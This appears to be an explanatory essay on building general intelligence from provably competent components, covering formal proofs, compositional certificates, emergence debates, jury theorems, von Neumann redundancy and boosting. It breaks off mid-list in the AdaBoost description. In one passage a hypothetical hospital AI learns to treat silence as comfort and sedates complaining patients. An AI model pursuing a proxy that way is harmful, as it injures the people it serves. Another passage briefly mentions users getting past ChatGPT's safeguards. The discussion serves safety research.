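# Building intelligence from provably smart components: the case for and against

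## What is the claim, and what would make a component provably smart?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and reason across roughly the range of problems that people can handle. Some researchers start with a theory of what intelligence is and derive a working design from it. Others build increasingly powerful learning systems, see what those can do, and look for explanations afterwards. In *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2021) calls the second approach more common, and large language models are its best-known product. Building from provably smart components is a strict form of the theory-first approach. Its advocates would assemble a general intelligence from components mathematically proved to be competent, join them so that the proof extends to the whole, and then use the whole to design better components.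 A component is any part of the system with its own inputs, outputs and task, such as a planner or a module that recognises objects.

The clearest early version of the claim comes from a mailing-list argument. In *RE: Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, Michael Wilson (2005) defended his own position and, more loosely, that of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a group that wanted advanced AI to be reliably friendly to people. He held that any set of rational components, put together in a rational framework, gives a combined system "that is still rational", because the framework restricts how the components can interact. He said that keeping such a system fast enough to use would be hard. He also said that he meant something specific by "rational" but had no space to describe it, so the claim is stated like a theorem without a definition of its main term.

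Taken apart, the full claim rests on four premises:

1. Designers can prove that individual components are competent.
2. Competence survives combination, so that proofs about the parts yield a proof about the whole.
3. The combined system can build components more competent than the ones it started with.
4. Proof is the right test of such a design, in preference to trial and measurement.

Someone can accept one of these premises without accepting the others. Wilson's sentence asserts only the second. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) expresses the same hope for what it calls a "componentized architecture", in which engineers use guarantees about the components, and how the components connect, to establish properties of the overall system. It adds that the field lacks the formal "algebra" to define and rank such designs. The third premise turns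 a method of careful engineering into a route to general intelligence, because without it the builders get a trustworthy system that becomes no smarter after they build it.

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue most plainly for the fourth premise in *Provably safe systems*. They say that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof no matter who or what wrote it. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) add that testing can miss serious faults. They give the example of ChatGPT, whose users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release, despite several months of detailed evaluation. Both arguments are about safety, though, and proving that a system will do no harm does not prove that it is good at anything.

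The rival idea is emergence. In the exchange Wilson was answering, Goertzel defined it as behaviour of a whole that one could in principle predict from its parts, but only by an extremely difficult computation. On this view, intelligence might arise from a great many simple artificial neurons as whirlpools arise from water molecules, an idea the computer designer Hillis (1988) called seductive.

### Formal systems, proofs and specifications

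A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and inference rules, which let one derive new statements from earlier ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by one of the rules. For example, a system might have the single axiom "0 is even" and the single rule that from "*n* is even" one may derive "*n* + 2 is even". The list "0 is even, 2 is even, 4 is even" is then a proof that 4 is even. Someone who had never heard of even numbers could check it line by line, and no proof in this system can end in "3 is even".

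Serious formal systems differ from this one in scale. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the standard axioms of set theory can encode all of mainstream mathematics. Finding a proof in such a system may take years, but checking one is still mechanical, and programs called proof assistants do it. Drămnesc, Jebelean and Stratulat (2026) explain in *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* that the reliability of one such program, Rocq (formerly Coq), rests on a small trusted kernel. This short piece of code does the final checking, however large and untidy the software that helped find the proof.

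A proof that a component is correct shows that it meets its specification, a precise account of what it must do. The specification usually has an input condition *P* and an output condition *Q*, and the proof must show that for every input *x* that satisfies *P*, the result *F*(*x*) stands in the relation *Q* to *x*. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists a model of the system and the property to verify among the things that verification needs.

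A certificate is evidence that a component meets its specification. A proof is the strongest kind, but Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of such a bound that converges with more computation. Statistical evidence can serve too. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, provided that conditions stay the same. That estimate would no longer hold if, for example, other drivers got used to such cars and drove more aggressively around them.

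### Four meanings of "provably smart"

The phrase can mean at least four things, and a proof of one is seldom a proof of another.

The most familiar guarantee is correct output. A sorting routine is correct if its result is in order and contains exactly the elements of the input. Drămnesc and colleagues proved both properties of their routine, with a machine checking every step. Both are necessary, because a program that always returns the empty list produces ordered output, and one that returns its input unchanged keeps all the elements.

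Another property is bounded running time. Some sorting methods need a number of steps that grows no faster than *n* log *n* for a list of *n* items, while cruder ones need on the order of *n*². A method can produce correct output however long it takes. Drămnesc and colleagues deliberately left running time out of their study, and they describe the first of their three versions as very inefficient. An example in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) shows how much running time can matter: a chess program that is certain to choose the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long to do so.

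"Smart" can also mean performing close to the best member of some class. Russell and Subramanian prove a result of this kind for programs that work against a deadline, with an automatic mail sorter as their illustration. Such a program runs a sequence of decision rules, from quick and crude to slow and accurate, and acts on the best answer it has when time runs out. Suppose that a learning algorithm supplies the rules from examples. Each learned rule is within ε of the best rule in its class, except with probability δ, and each estimate of a rule's quality is off by at most ε<sub>q</sub>, except with probability δ<sub>q</sub>. If the best possible sequence has *m* rules, then the program assembled from the learned rules falls short of it by at most

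ε + 2ε<sub>q</sub>, with probability greater than 1 − *m*(δ + δ<sub>q</sub>).

The ε is the loss from having slightly inferior rules. The other term has a factor of two because the assembler can both overrate the sequence it picks and underrate the one it should have picked. With ε = 0.02, ε<sub>q</sub> = 0.01, five rules, and a chance of one in a thousand for each kind of failure, the shortfall is at most 0.04 with probability above 99 per cent. The theorem guarantees only that the program is close to the best the class of rules allows, which will still be poor if every rule in the class is poor.

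In the most demanding sense, a component is provably smart if there is a proof that no alternative does better. A sorting network, for example, is a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a given number of inputs in order, and the smallest one for nine inputs has 25 comparators. In *Formalizing Size-Optimal Sorting Networks*, Cruz-Filipe and Schneider-Kamp (2015) describe the computer search that established this and the formal theory they built to check it, which exposed small gaps in their handwritten proofs. Showing that a network with 25 comparators sorts correctly requires examining only that network, but showing that 25 is the minimum requires ruling out every network with 24. Russell and Subramanian apply the idea of optimality to agents, calling an agent bounded-optimal if it runs the best program its machine could run in its environment. They prove this only for very simple agents,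 and theorems about what is provable limit how far such proofs can extend to programs of general ability.

### Why sorting is easy to specify and conversation is not

Sorting can be specified in one line, but Drămnesc and colleagues describe several ways to formalise "the same elements": counting occurrences, matching up positions, or comparing multisets (collections in which repeats count but order does not). The choice affects how long and awkward the proofs become, but it doesn't change what sorting is, because all these definitions give the same result on any pair of lists.

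The property "understands a conversation" is hard to specify formally. The input condition is easy, since any sequence of remarks will do. The output condition might require the reply to be relevant, true or helpful, or to reflect what the speaker meant. Each of these criteria needs a definition that settles every possible exchange in advance, and two reasonable definitions would disagree about a great many cases. A person can judge a given reply easily enough, but has no formula to give a proof checker. *VERIFAI* (2019), which introduces a toolkit for analysing systems with learned parts, lists conversing in natural language among the perceptual tasks for which a formal specification is "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to write.

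*VERIFAI* avoids the problem by specifying how the whole system should behave in its surroundings. For example, a specification can require a car to keep its distance from pedestrians without defining in pixels what a pedestrian looks like. Similarly, the makers of a booking assistant could require that it never charge a card before the customer confirms, and perhaps prove that it never does. That guarantee would be useful, but it is much weaker than a proof that the assistant understands the customer.

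Ordinary programming lies between sorting and conversation, and the same difficulty arises there. *Intent Formalization* (2026) identifies validating specifications as the central bottleneck, because only the user can say whether a specification is the right one. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a system of the same name that separately translates written descriptions of software tasks and their tests into the language of the proof assistant Lean, to detect conflicts between them. Over six runs on 349 conflicted tasks, it detected 1,301 of 2,094 cases, or 62 per cent. Of 99 wrong verdicts that the researchers audited, 69 per cent arose in the step that tries to line up the two translations, and another 20 per cent came from specifications that were incorrect or too narrow. The main obstacle was getting two formal texts to mean the same thing, rather than checking the proofs, even though the tasks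 had already been written down with care.

### Computing a certificate for the whole from those of its parts

The second premise needs a composition rule, which is a procedure that combines the components' outputs into the output of the whole, and a way to carry certificates through it. The sorting routine of Drămnesc and colleagues meets both requirements. Given the list 4, 7, 2, 5, 9, its splitting part starts a sorted pile with 4 and 7. It puts 2 on the front of the pile, sets 5 aside because it fits at neither end, and puts 9 on the back. That leaves the pile 2, 4, 7, 9 and the remainder 5. The routine sorts the remainder by the same method, and a merging part combines the two lists into 2, 4, 5, 7, 9.

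One proof shows that the splitter produces a sorted pile and a remainder that together hold exactly the original elements. Another shows that the merger combines two sorted lists into one sorted list that holds the elements of both. To prove the whole routine correct, we assume that it works on every smaller list. The splitter puts at least two elements in the pile, so the remainder is smaller than the original list, and the routine sorts it. The merger then receives two sorted lists and returns one sorted list with all the original elements. This argument doesn't depend on how the merger works, only on the splitter guaranteeing what the merger requires.

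Statistical certificates can also be combined, but this requires stronger assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of two redundant obstacle detectors. If each fails at most once in a thousand times, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in a million. This bound depends on independence, so if fog blinds both detectors, the true figure could be close to one in a thousand.

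A combination of optimal programs is sometimes optimal too, if it runs on a machine that is faster by a fixed factor. Russell and Subramanian build an agent for unknown deadlines by running, one after another, the best programs for deadlines of 1, 2, 4, 8 units of time and so on. The earlier programs together use less time than the latest one, so running them first at most doubles the time needed. Rounding a deadline up to the next in the series at most doubles it again. In their worked example, a machine four times as fast makes up for both.

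These are separate results with separate proofs. The working paper *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence* (de los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, March 2026) proposes a general form for such results. It uses category theory, the mathematics of how structures map onto one another and fit together, to describe an architecture as a wiring diagram of parts and an agent as one way of implementing it. A certificate for an agent has three pieces: a general theorem that certain hypotheses imply a certain conclusion; a translation of the theorem's vocabulary into the agent's actual parts; and evidence that the hypotheses hold for this agent. The theorem needs no new proof for each new agent. Suppose the theorem is that if an updating rule shrinks the distance between any two tables of numbers by a fixed factor below 1, repeated updating settles on the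 same table wherever it starts. The translation identifies "updating rule" with the agent's learning step. The evidence is a calculation showing that the factor is 0.9.

They define a compositional certificate operator, ⊙, that combines certificates for two subagents into one for the agent made of both. It applies under three conditions. The two vocabularies must fit together into a vocabulary for the whole. The evidence for the parts, perhaps with some checkable assumptions about the interface between them, must cover the hypotheses of the theorem about the whole. Finally, a mechanical construction must produce evidence for the whole that the checker accepts.

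The sorting routine illustrates the second condition, since the theorem about the whole needs a sorted pile and a smaller remainder, and the splitter's proof guarantees both. The third condition is more troubling because it assumes most of what one hoped to get. Its operator yields a certificate whenever somebody has a mechanical way of making one, but it does not supply that method. The definition also does not explain where the theorem about the whole comes from. Drămnesc and colleagues had to devise theirs, along with the supporting lemmas, one of which took 55 steps to prove. The operator also does not match the structure of the sorting routine. It concerns subagents joined by the product ⊗, which in category theory ordinarily means placing systems side by side, whereas the splitter passes its output to the merger.

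de los Riscos and colleagues are open about how provisional this is. They mark the whole part of the paper that contains the operator as deprecated and due for revision, although they stand by the ideas behind it. An appendix states a theorem on which compatible agents combine into an admissible agent of the combined architecture, and describes it as justifying modular AGI construction mathematically; it comes without a proof, and proving the appendix's theorems is on their list of next steps. They work out no combined certificate for any pair of components. The agent they do work through learns by keeping a table with one estimated value for each pairing of a situation with an action, and there the implementation matches its abstract description exactly. When they replace the table with a small neural network the match generally fails, because training adjusts weights that many estimates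 share, so that correcting one estimate disturbs others. A looser, approximate notion of matching might cover such networks, but they leave its formulation open.

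## Why not let intelligence emerge from simple parts?

Proving that a component is competent requires understanding it, and emergence seems to offer a way to build intelligence without that understanding. If neurons produce thought as water molecules produce whirlpools, a builder could connect enough artificial neurons and wait for thought to emerge. Hillis (1988), in *Intelligence as an Emergent Behavior; or, The Songs of Eden*, saw that this appeals to would-be builders because understanding intelligence is difficult and probably a long way off. But he also saw that the idea doesn't explain how to connect the neurons or give any reason to expect that the result would think.

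Hillis thought builders could make a lot of progress with a little understanding, without a full theory, and he gave two examples. In the first, physicists simulate a fluid with particles that all have the same mass and speed, move along a hexagonal grid and collide like billiard balls. Real molecules behave quite differently, but the simulation conserves energy and the number of particles, which is enough to produce realistic vortices and turbulence. In the second, Hillis evolved programs that sorted numbers through patterns of comparisons and exchanges. The better sorters were more likely to survive, and the survivors combined their code, with occasional random mutations. After tens of thousands of generations, he had very efficient sorting programs. He did not understand in detail how they worked, and if the experiment had failed, he would have had little idea how to fix it.

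The fluid example is weaker than it looks because, as Hillis himself says, the physicists who built the model knew a lot about fluids and so knew which features to keep. Nobody in 1988 knew this about thought. The sorting example is compatible with requiring proof. Hillis's programs were sorting networks, and such a network sorts every input correctly if it correctly sorts every sequence of zeros and ones. With nine inputs there are only 512 such sequences, so anyone can prove an evolved network correct by trying them all, without knowing how evolution found it. A component of obscure origin can therefore be proved correct, provided that its specification is as clear as the one for sorting.

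Hillis also estimated how big an emergent intelligence would have to be. Experiments on memorising syllables suggested that people commit far less than 100 bits a second to long-term memory. Even at 100 bits a second, learning for sixteen hours a day would add up to less than 50 billion bits in twenty years. Hillis guessed that an intelligent machine would need about a billion bits, give or take a factor of a hundred. He thought it would have to access its memory at about 10¹¹ bits per second. The Connection Machine, a parallel computer he had designed with 65,536 processors, could already do that, so on his figures the obstacle was knowing what to run on it.

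He guessed that an emergent system would serve as a substrate for intelligence, much as metabolism supports the workings of genes, and that people would then have to teach it human knowledge as they teach a child. Language models trained on human writing have since made a similar idea familiar. The idea is compatible with both sides of the dispute, because symbolic thought could have its own rules, which people could study even if nobody understood the layer beneath.

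### Does "emergent" explain anything?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, later made a harsher version of Hillis's complaint in *The Futility of Emergence* (2007). He objected to treating "emergence" as an explanation in its own right. He argued that calling intelligence "an emergent phenomenon", without saying more, adds no new predictions about minds. He suggested deleting the word "emergent" from such sentences to see whether they lose anything. He added that the usual definition, taken literally, covers everything above the level of quarks. He accepted the phrase "emerges from" when a specific model follows it, as when chemistry is said to emerge from interactions between atoms, which quantum electrodynamics describes in detail.

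Some readers thought the word "emergent" could be made more informative. DragonGod's *Reply to The Futility of Emergence*, which appeared about ten years later on the discussion site LessWrong, defines a property of a whole as emergent if it arises from the interaction of the parts and the parts do not have it to any degree. Under this definition, a claim of emergence can be tested. If consciousness is an emergent property of the brain, then single neurons are not conscious at all, and finding a slightly conscious neuron would refute the claim. DragonGod compared the word to "recursive". Knowing that the sorting method quicksort is recursive narrows down how it could work, though that is not enough to write it.

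Commenters replied that the definition is too broad, since it also covers a house that is fit to live in when its planks are not, and a brain that weighs more than a kilogram when no neuron does. Another commenter, philh, recalled Yudkowsky telling an earlier critic that everyone who defends the word "emergence" gives it a different meaning. Later uses support Yudkowsky's point. *Emergence Spirals* (2025) reserves the word for systems that settle into a new stable state on which something further can build, as commerce builds on a transport network. A commenter under *Seq Rerun The Futility of Emergence* mentioned a neuroeconomics textbook that uses "emergent" for psychological phenomena that may be impossible, even in principle, to reduce to a lower-level science.

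DragonGod's sense of emergence is harmless for a builder. Drămnesc and colleagues proved the sorting routine correct even though it is emergent by that definition, since the whole can sort an arbitrary list and neither its splitter nor its merger can. Emergence threatens a proof only if it means that nobody can work out in advance what the whole will do. The most sustained argument about that took place on SL4, a mailing list about the future of advanced technology.

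### The argument on SL4

Richard Loosemore made the case against guarantees in a series of 2005 posts, which he gathered in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4* (2006). He starts from systems of many simple units that exchange messages, respond to outside influences and adapt. Most such systems become chaotic, and some freeze in one state as soon as they start. A minority settle into orderly large-scale patterns, which do not seem derivable by any known mathematics from the rules the units follow.

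Loosemore's example is Life, a game devised by the mathematician John Conway. It runs on a grid of cells that are either live or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce "gliders", small shapes that move across the grid, and "glider guns" that keep producing gliders. Loosemore asked for a set of equations that would derive descriptions of all such regular forms from the rules. He wrote that no one will ever find these equations because they do not exist.

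Loosemore then applied this to AI. Designers choose the parts, decide how they interact and assume they know what the whole will do. Some of his opponents wanted an AGI whose parts use Bayesian reasoning, updating their beliefs by the rules of probability, and expected the whole to reason the same way. Loosemore compared this to tiling a gently curved surface with flat tiles, which fit well in any small area but not over a large one. Such a system might work well for a while on knowledge its programmers had arranged for it, then gradually fail as it began to learn for itself. He concluded that if working AGIs are complex in this sense, an absolute guarantee that one will be friendly is impossible, although weaker evidence might still be available.

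Yudkowsky answered part of this by appealing to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent that weighs every computable explanation of what it observes and picks the action with the best expected result. He bet that he could describe how AIXI, given infinite computing power, would handle any three subtleties of real intelligence that Loosemore named. Loosemore replied that Ptolemy's astronomers could have said the same, because with enough epicycles (circles moving on circles) they could reproduce any motion of the planets, yet they were wrong about the mechanism. He was right that the bet proves little about machines that people can build. An ideal can define good reasoning without showing that any arrangement of parts could come close to it with a realistic amount of computing power.

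Wilson, who defended the Singularity Institute's side, had already conceded much of this in September 2005. He said that a design that met the institute's requirements looked possible with unlimited computing power, and that the critical question was whether a practical one existed. He knew of nobody else working on that question.

He had also narrowed the demand for predictability to the system's goals, which had to stay within known bounds. Its thoughts and actions could be surprising, so a machine might be complex in some respects and simple in others, like many existing technologies. To keep the goals within bounds, he would restrict how the parts could interact. If a property holds at the start and every permitted step preserves it, it will always hold, even if the steps are otherwise unpredictable. In chess, for example, nobody can predict how a game will go, but a bishop that starts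 on a light square will always be on a light square, because every move it can make keeps it on the same colour.

This restriction rules out many methods. Wilson listed genetic algorithms, neural networks whose connections change as they run, and other techniques that do not reliably obey constraints or guarantee minimum performance. He admitted that he had at first thought no practical design was possible without them. He later came to believe that all of them had acceptable replacements, but he called this a personal opinion, and the demonstration he was working on was not ready. He thought emergence probably could produce an AGI, given enough brute force, neuroscience or luck, but he considered this a very bad idea because the result would probably be hostile to human goals. His case for proof, like that of Tegmark and Omohundro, was therefore mainly about safety.

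Ben Goertzel took a position between the two. He defined emergent behavior as predictable in principle but not in practice. This describes Life better than Loosemore's account does, because anyone can find out what a pattern will do by running the rules, but there is no shortcut. Goertzel also distinguished emergence from randomness, since an algorithm may or may not show emergence whether or not it has random steps. Life, for example, shows emergence but contains no randomness. Wilson agreed in principle, but he thought that random methods and emergence tend to go together in practice.

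When the argument turned to method in October, Loosemore said that "Proofs are for mathematicians", and compared proving something about an AGI to proving that no tree could ever evolve with a red smiley face on every leaf. Wilson replied that an AGI open to formal proof would be more like software than an organism. This partly answers Loosemore's comparison, since trees were not designed to be easy to analyse.

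Loosemore proposed experiments instead. He wanted a development environment in which someone without expert programming skills could build a hundred complete cognitive systems with different local mechanisms, feed them the same data, compare their behaviour, and build another hundred the next week. Researchers could also give small systems different motivations, put them together in simple virtual worlds, and watch how they cooperated or responded to threats. Wilson found the motivation experiments reasonable in outline, and similar to ones Goertzel had long favoured, but far too dangerous as a way to find a safe design. He warned that trial and error with a powerful machine's motives would probably get everyone killed.

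He also doubted the speed of the search. People can design and enter only so much in a week, so a hundred systems would have to be either very simple or very similar. Wilson pointed to Eurisko, a self-modifying program for which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat tried hundreds of handmade heuristics (rules of thumb), while the program itself explored variations between his revisions. Wilson accepted that Loosemore's plan could work if intelligence really did divide into modules and someone had already built all the essential ones, but he said the hard work would then be specifying and building an "adequate set". Wilson's own side faces the same difficulty, because a framework that keeps rational components rational does not determine which components a general intelligence needs.

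### From Life to designed systems

Loosemore was right that no general method can exist for Life. The game can simulate any computer, so no procedure can decide, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will eventually die out. Yet what happens to many particular patterns is easy to prove. Four live cells in a two-by-two square on an otherwise empty grid will stay as they are forever, because each has three live neighbours and survives, while no dead cell has more than two, so none comes to life. The proof for a glider is only slightly longer. After four steps the same shape reappears one cell further along the diagonal, and because the rules are the same everywhere, it will keep going for as long as it meets nothing.

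An engineer is like someone who gets to choose the pattern. She needs a proof only about the system she builds, not a method that works for every possible system, and she can reject designs she has no proof for. Programmers already do this. No procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will stop, but the sorting routine of Drămnesc and colleagues must stop, because each round leaves it a shorter list. So even though underivable systems exist, guarantees are still possible for systems that people design to be analysable.

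Loosemore also argued from experience. He said that researchers had studied vast numbers of adaptive systems and never found one whose global behaviour matched its local mechanisms, so a Bayesian system made of Bayesian parts would be a freak case. But people who study complex systems pick them because they behave surprisingly, so their examples are weak evidence about systems that engineers choose for being predictable. The sorting routine, for example, puts each shorter list in order and the whole list too, which programmers consider normal.

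Loosemore had foreseen this reply. He granted that the reasoning core of a Bayesian machine might well be as predictable as an ordinary program. The trouble would come from the parts around it that learn from a real environment, form new and more abstract concepts, and connect them to things in the world. He challenged his opponents to show a working system that did this without any mechanism liable to become complex. They had none, and Wilson replied that nobody had yet built a complete AGI of any kind. Loosemore admitted in a postscript that he had not proved that a Bayesian AGI must be complex, only that the signs pointed overwhelmingly that way. His claim of impossibility therefore rests on the fact that nobody has done it for a system that learns.

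Learning also creates a problem for Wilson's narrower requirement. Suppose a hospital machine has the fixed goal of keeping patients comfortable, and nothing it does can alter the line of code that states this goal. The machine still has to learn what comfort looks like. If it learns to treat silence as comfort, it may start sedating patients who complain. The stated goal would be unchanged, and a proof of that would be correct. Wilson separated the question of which goals a machine should have from the question of whether its goals stay fixed, but the link between a stated goal and the world is part of both questions. The bishop is an easier case because the colour of a square doesn't depend on learning.

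### A thousand species and one human

In a 2010 argument in the comments on multifoliaterose's LessWrong post *Existential Risk and Public Relations*, a commenter called komponisto doubted that narrow AI, which does one kind of task, differs fundamentally from general AI (AGI). He thought building AGI would mean assembling thousands or even millions of narrow components, so he thought it was more likely a century or two away than a few decades.

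Yudkowsky asked what, other than a miracle, would happen once the thousand components were in place. He ruled out millions of components because the human genome is too small to specify that many. Komponisto answered that the machine would have so many abilities, from playing chess to booking flights, that its effect on the world would match a human's. A version with 900 components, he said, would be more like a squirrel that could play chess and search the web. He based this on the view that the brain is a bundle of specialised modules that only feels like one flexible mind.

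Yudkowsky asked, as an analogy, whether a thousand species with a thousand different abilities would equal a human if they cooperated, and if not, what would be missing. One participant was inclined to say yes, but suspected that the word "cooperated" allowed too much. Another asked whether the combined creature could read, or learn to. Archer fish shoot down insects with jets of water and chameleons move their eyes independently, but it is hard to see how any number of such abilities would add up to reading.

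Komponisto said that a thousand modules could make a powerful optimiser, provided that a sufficiently powerful optimisation process controlled how they cooperated. WrongBot, another commenter, thought this circular because it seemed to require a powerful optimiser to run the modules. Komponisto had meant the process that built the machine, not a component that controlled it from inside. That process could be a team of programmers or natural selection, which is not intelligent and arrives at its designs by long trial and error. WrongBot accepted the clarification but still doubted that many small modules were the quickest route to AGI.

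Once clarified, the answer moves the problem from the parts to their arrangement. However long the list of abilities gets, someone or something still has to find a way to connect them into a mind. Natural selection shows that this can happen without understanding, but anyone who relies on a similar search ends up with a result they don't understand, as Hillis did with his sorting programs. Hillis could at least check his programs against a one-line specification, and there is no such specification for a mind. Wilson's version has the same gap, because nearly everything in it depends on the "rational framework", which he had not described.

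Yudkowsky also thought a mind has parts. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes general intelligence as a large system of specialised processes, organised in five levels: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Unlike the parts in komponisto's proposal, these processes depend on one another. A chess module can work without a booking module, but deliberation is made up of thoughts, and thoughts of concepts. Loosemore complained on SL4 that the scheme had not solved the problem of tying concepts to the world, and Wilson conceded that it offered only an abstract solution, without much detail on how to build one.

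This kind of dependence led the AI researcher Kristinn Thórisson to reject building minds by divide and conquer. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (2009), he argues that solving a problem piece by piece works only if somebody can put the pieces back together, and that nothing guarantees this when each piece rests on its own assumptions. He considers the mind a large system of many different, densely connected parts, so any way of dividing it will cut connections that matter. He writes that one cannot understand an ecosystem by studying a single lake and three of its species.

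He had built such systems himself. One was an artificial radio host that learned, while talking to people, to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. Another, built with colleagues at Honda, let the company's ASIMO robot play board games with children. Some of his group's systems had more than 80 modules. They worked, but programmers had written every module by hand and fixed in advance what it could receive and send. Some parts, such as the speech recognisers, came from other companies and could not be changed. After a decade of using a method designed to make such systems grow, he judged that it improved on ordinary practice linearly at best.

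Thórisson could not add any ability that involves all the modules at once, such as attention or learning that reshapes the whole architecture. Attention has to shift computing power to whatever matters at the moment, anywhere in the system. He concluded that people should stop designing the architecture by hand and instead create systems that write their own code and organise themselves.

His evidence comes from handmade software, mostly his own, and shows that this way of working is hard to scale, not that a mind cannot have parts. Still, his objection matters for certificates, because the proof for the sorting routine depends on the splitter always guaranteeing the merger the same thing. If attention can deprive the splitter of computing time, or learning can change what it passes on, that guarantee no longer holds unless the proof already covers every such change. Russell and Subramanian's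 mail sorter shows that a proof can allow for parts that learn, but it runs its rules in a fixed order on a single task, and the rules do not rewrite one another. Thórisson's remedy would make proof harder still, because a system that keeps reorganising itself would have to produce its own new certificate for each new arrangement.

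## When do competent parts make a more competent whole?

Thórisson's objection concerns parts that depend heavily on one another. The oldest theorem about combining components, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, assumes instead that their errors are independent, meaning that one component's error makes another's neither more nor less likely. Suppose that a group must choose between two answers, one of them right, and that each member is right with the same probability *p*, which is greater than one half. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty.

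The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes in a large group settles near *p*, the chance that each voter is right. Since *p* is above one half, the majority is almost always right. With 101 voters who are each right 60 per cent of the time, the average number of correct votes is 60.6, with a standard deviation of about 5. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer votes are correct, which is roughly two standard deviations below the average. This happens about 2 per cent of the time, so the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time.

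Majority voting is a composition rule that requires little knowledge of the voters. You don't have to know how they reach their answers, only how often they are right and that their errors are independent, which is the harder condition to meet.

### What a shared cause of error does to a vote

Voters who never speak to one another can still make the same mistakes, because they may have seen the same evidence, learned the same concepts and methods, or had their judgement impaired by the same hot or noisy room. Suppose a convincing but lying witness fools every voter in a fifth of cases, and each voter is right 75 per cent of the time in the rest. Each voter is still right in 60 per cent of cases overall. But the majority of the 101 is now nearly always right when there is no lying witness and always wrong when there is one, so it is right 80 per cent of the time instead of 98, and adding more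 voters would not raise that above 80.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, proved the general result. Their jurors all interpret the same evidence, and their votes are independent only once that evidence is fixed. As the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading. That probability also limits how much confidence a verdict can justify. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and the evidence is misleading one time in five, even a unanimous vote by ten million jurors justifies only 80 per cent confidence in guilt, so a court that required 95 per cent could never convict.

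The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why Condorcet's theorem can seldom be saved by treating the votes' shared causes as given. Doing so makes the votes independent again, but the theorem also assumes that each voter is more likely to be right than wrong. That assumption fails when, for example, the shared cause is a lying witness. Neural networks trained on much the same text also share much of their evidence, and only experiments can show how much their errors overlap.

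### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, applied voting to the insides of a computer. He gave these lectures in 1952 and published them in 1956, when computers ran on vacuum tubes that often failed. One of his basic parts, the majority organ, has three input lines and puts out whatever at least two of them carry. It misfires with probability ε. If the three inputs ought to agree, and each is independently wrong with probability η, then at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³, and the output is wrong with probability

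ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A designer can build a machine in triplicate, let majority organs vote on the results, and repeat the process with the enlarged machine. If the probability ε that a majority organ misfires is below one sixth, the error settles at a low level. Otherwise it drifts towards one half, and the output becomes no more informative than a coin toss. When the organs misfire 8 per cent of the time, the final error is about 10 per cent. It can't fall below 8 per cent, because nothing comes after the last organ to correct its mistakes.

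To get below that floor, von Neumann replaced each line with a bundle of lines, a method he called multiplexing. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93 per cent of its lines carry a pulse and "no" if at most 7 per cent do, so no single faulty part can spoil the result. He calculated how large the bundles must be for a machine of 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting every five microseconds, to run for eight hours between errors. If the parts fail once in 200 operations, each bundle needs about 14,000 lines. A quarter more lines would make the machine 1,600 times as reliable. He considered multiplexing impractical with the technology of the time, though perhaps not unreasonable for neurons. His method for single lines was far worse, because it roughly tripled the number of parts for every step of a calculation. A calculation 160 steps deep would need about 2 × 10⁷⁶ times as many parts.

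Each stage has to scramble the lines of a bundle to keep errors independent, because otherwise errors that began in one organ would travel together and outvote the correct signals. Von Neumann also admitted that a real part's chance of failing depends on its history and surroundings. His method starts with a network designed as though every part were perfect. Multiplexing makes the real machine behave more like that design, but it doesn't change what the design computes.

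### Boosting: choosing the examples so that errors differ

Whether components make independent errors is partly a matter of luck. Boosting avoids relying on luck by training each new component on the mistakes of the earlier ones. It starts from a weak learner, a method that takes labelled examples and produces a rule that does slightly better than guessing. The computer scientists Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant had asked whether any weak learner could be turned into one of arbitrarily high accuracy. Kearns argued convincingly against simply running the weak learner many times and taking a majority vote, because the runs may all produce much the same rule.

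Schapire (1990), in *The Strength of Weak Learnability*, proved that rules only slightly better than guessing can be combined into a more accurate one. His method trains three rules. The first sees the original examples. The second sees a mixture in which the first rule is right exactly half the time, so the first rule does no better than guessing there. The third sees only examples on which the first two disagree. The three rules then take a majority vote. If each has an error rate of at most *a* on its own examples, the vote has an error rate of at most 3*a*² − 2*a*³ on the original ones.

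This is the same expression that von Neumann found for three independent inputs, but Schapire relies on the choice of examples instead of assuming independence. If the basic rules are wrong 40 per cent of the time, one round of the construction reduces the error to 35 per cent. Four more rounds, each applied to the results of the last, reduce it to about 28, 20, 10 and then 3 per cent. The full construction uses 3⁵ = 243 basic rules.

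Freund and Schapire (1997), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*, replaced this tree of votes with a simpler procedure called AdaBoost. For rules that answer yes or no, it works like this:

1. Give every training example the same weight.
2. Have the weak learner produce a rule for the weighted examples. The rule's error ε is the share of the total weight that lies on examples it gets wrong.
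3. Multiply the weight of every example the rule gets right by β = ε/(1 − ε), and leave the other weights alone.
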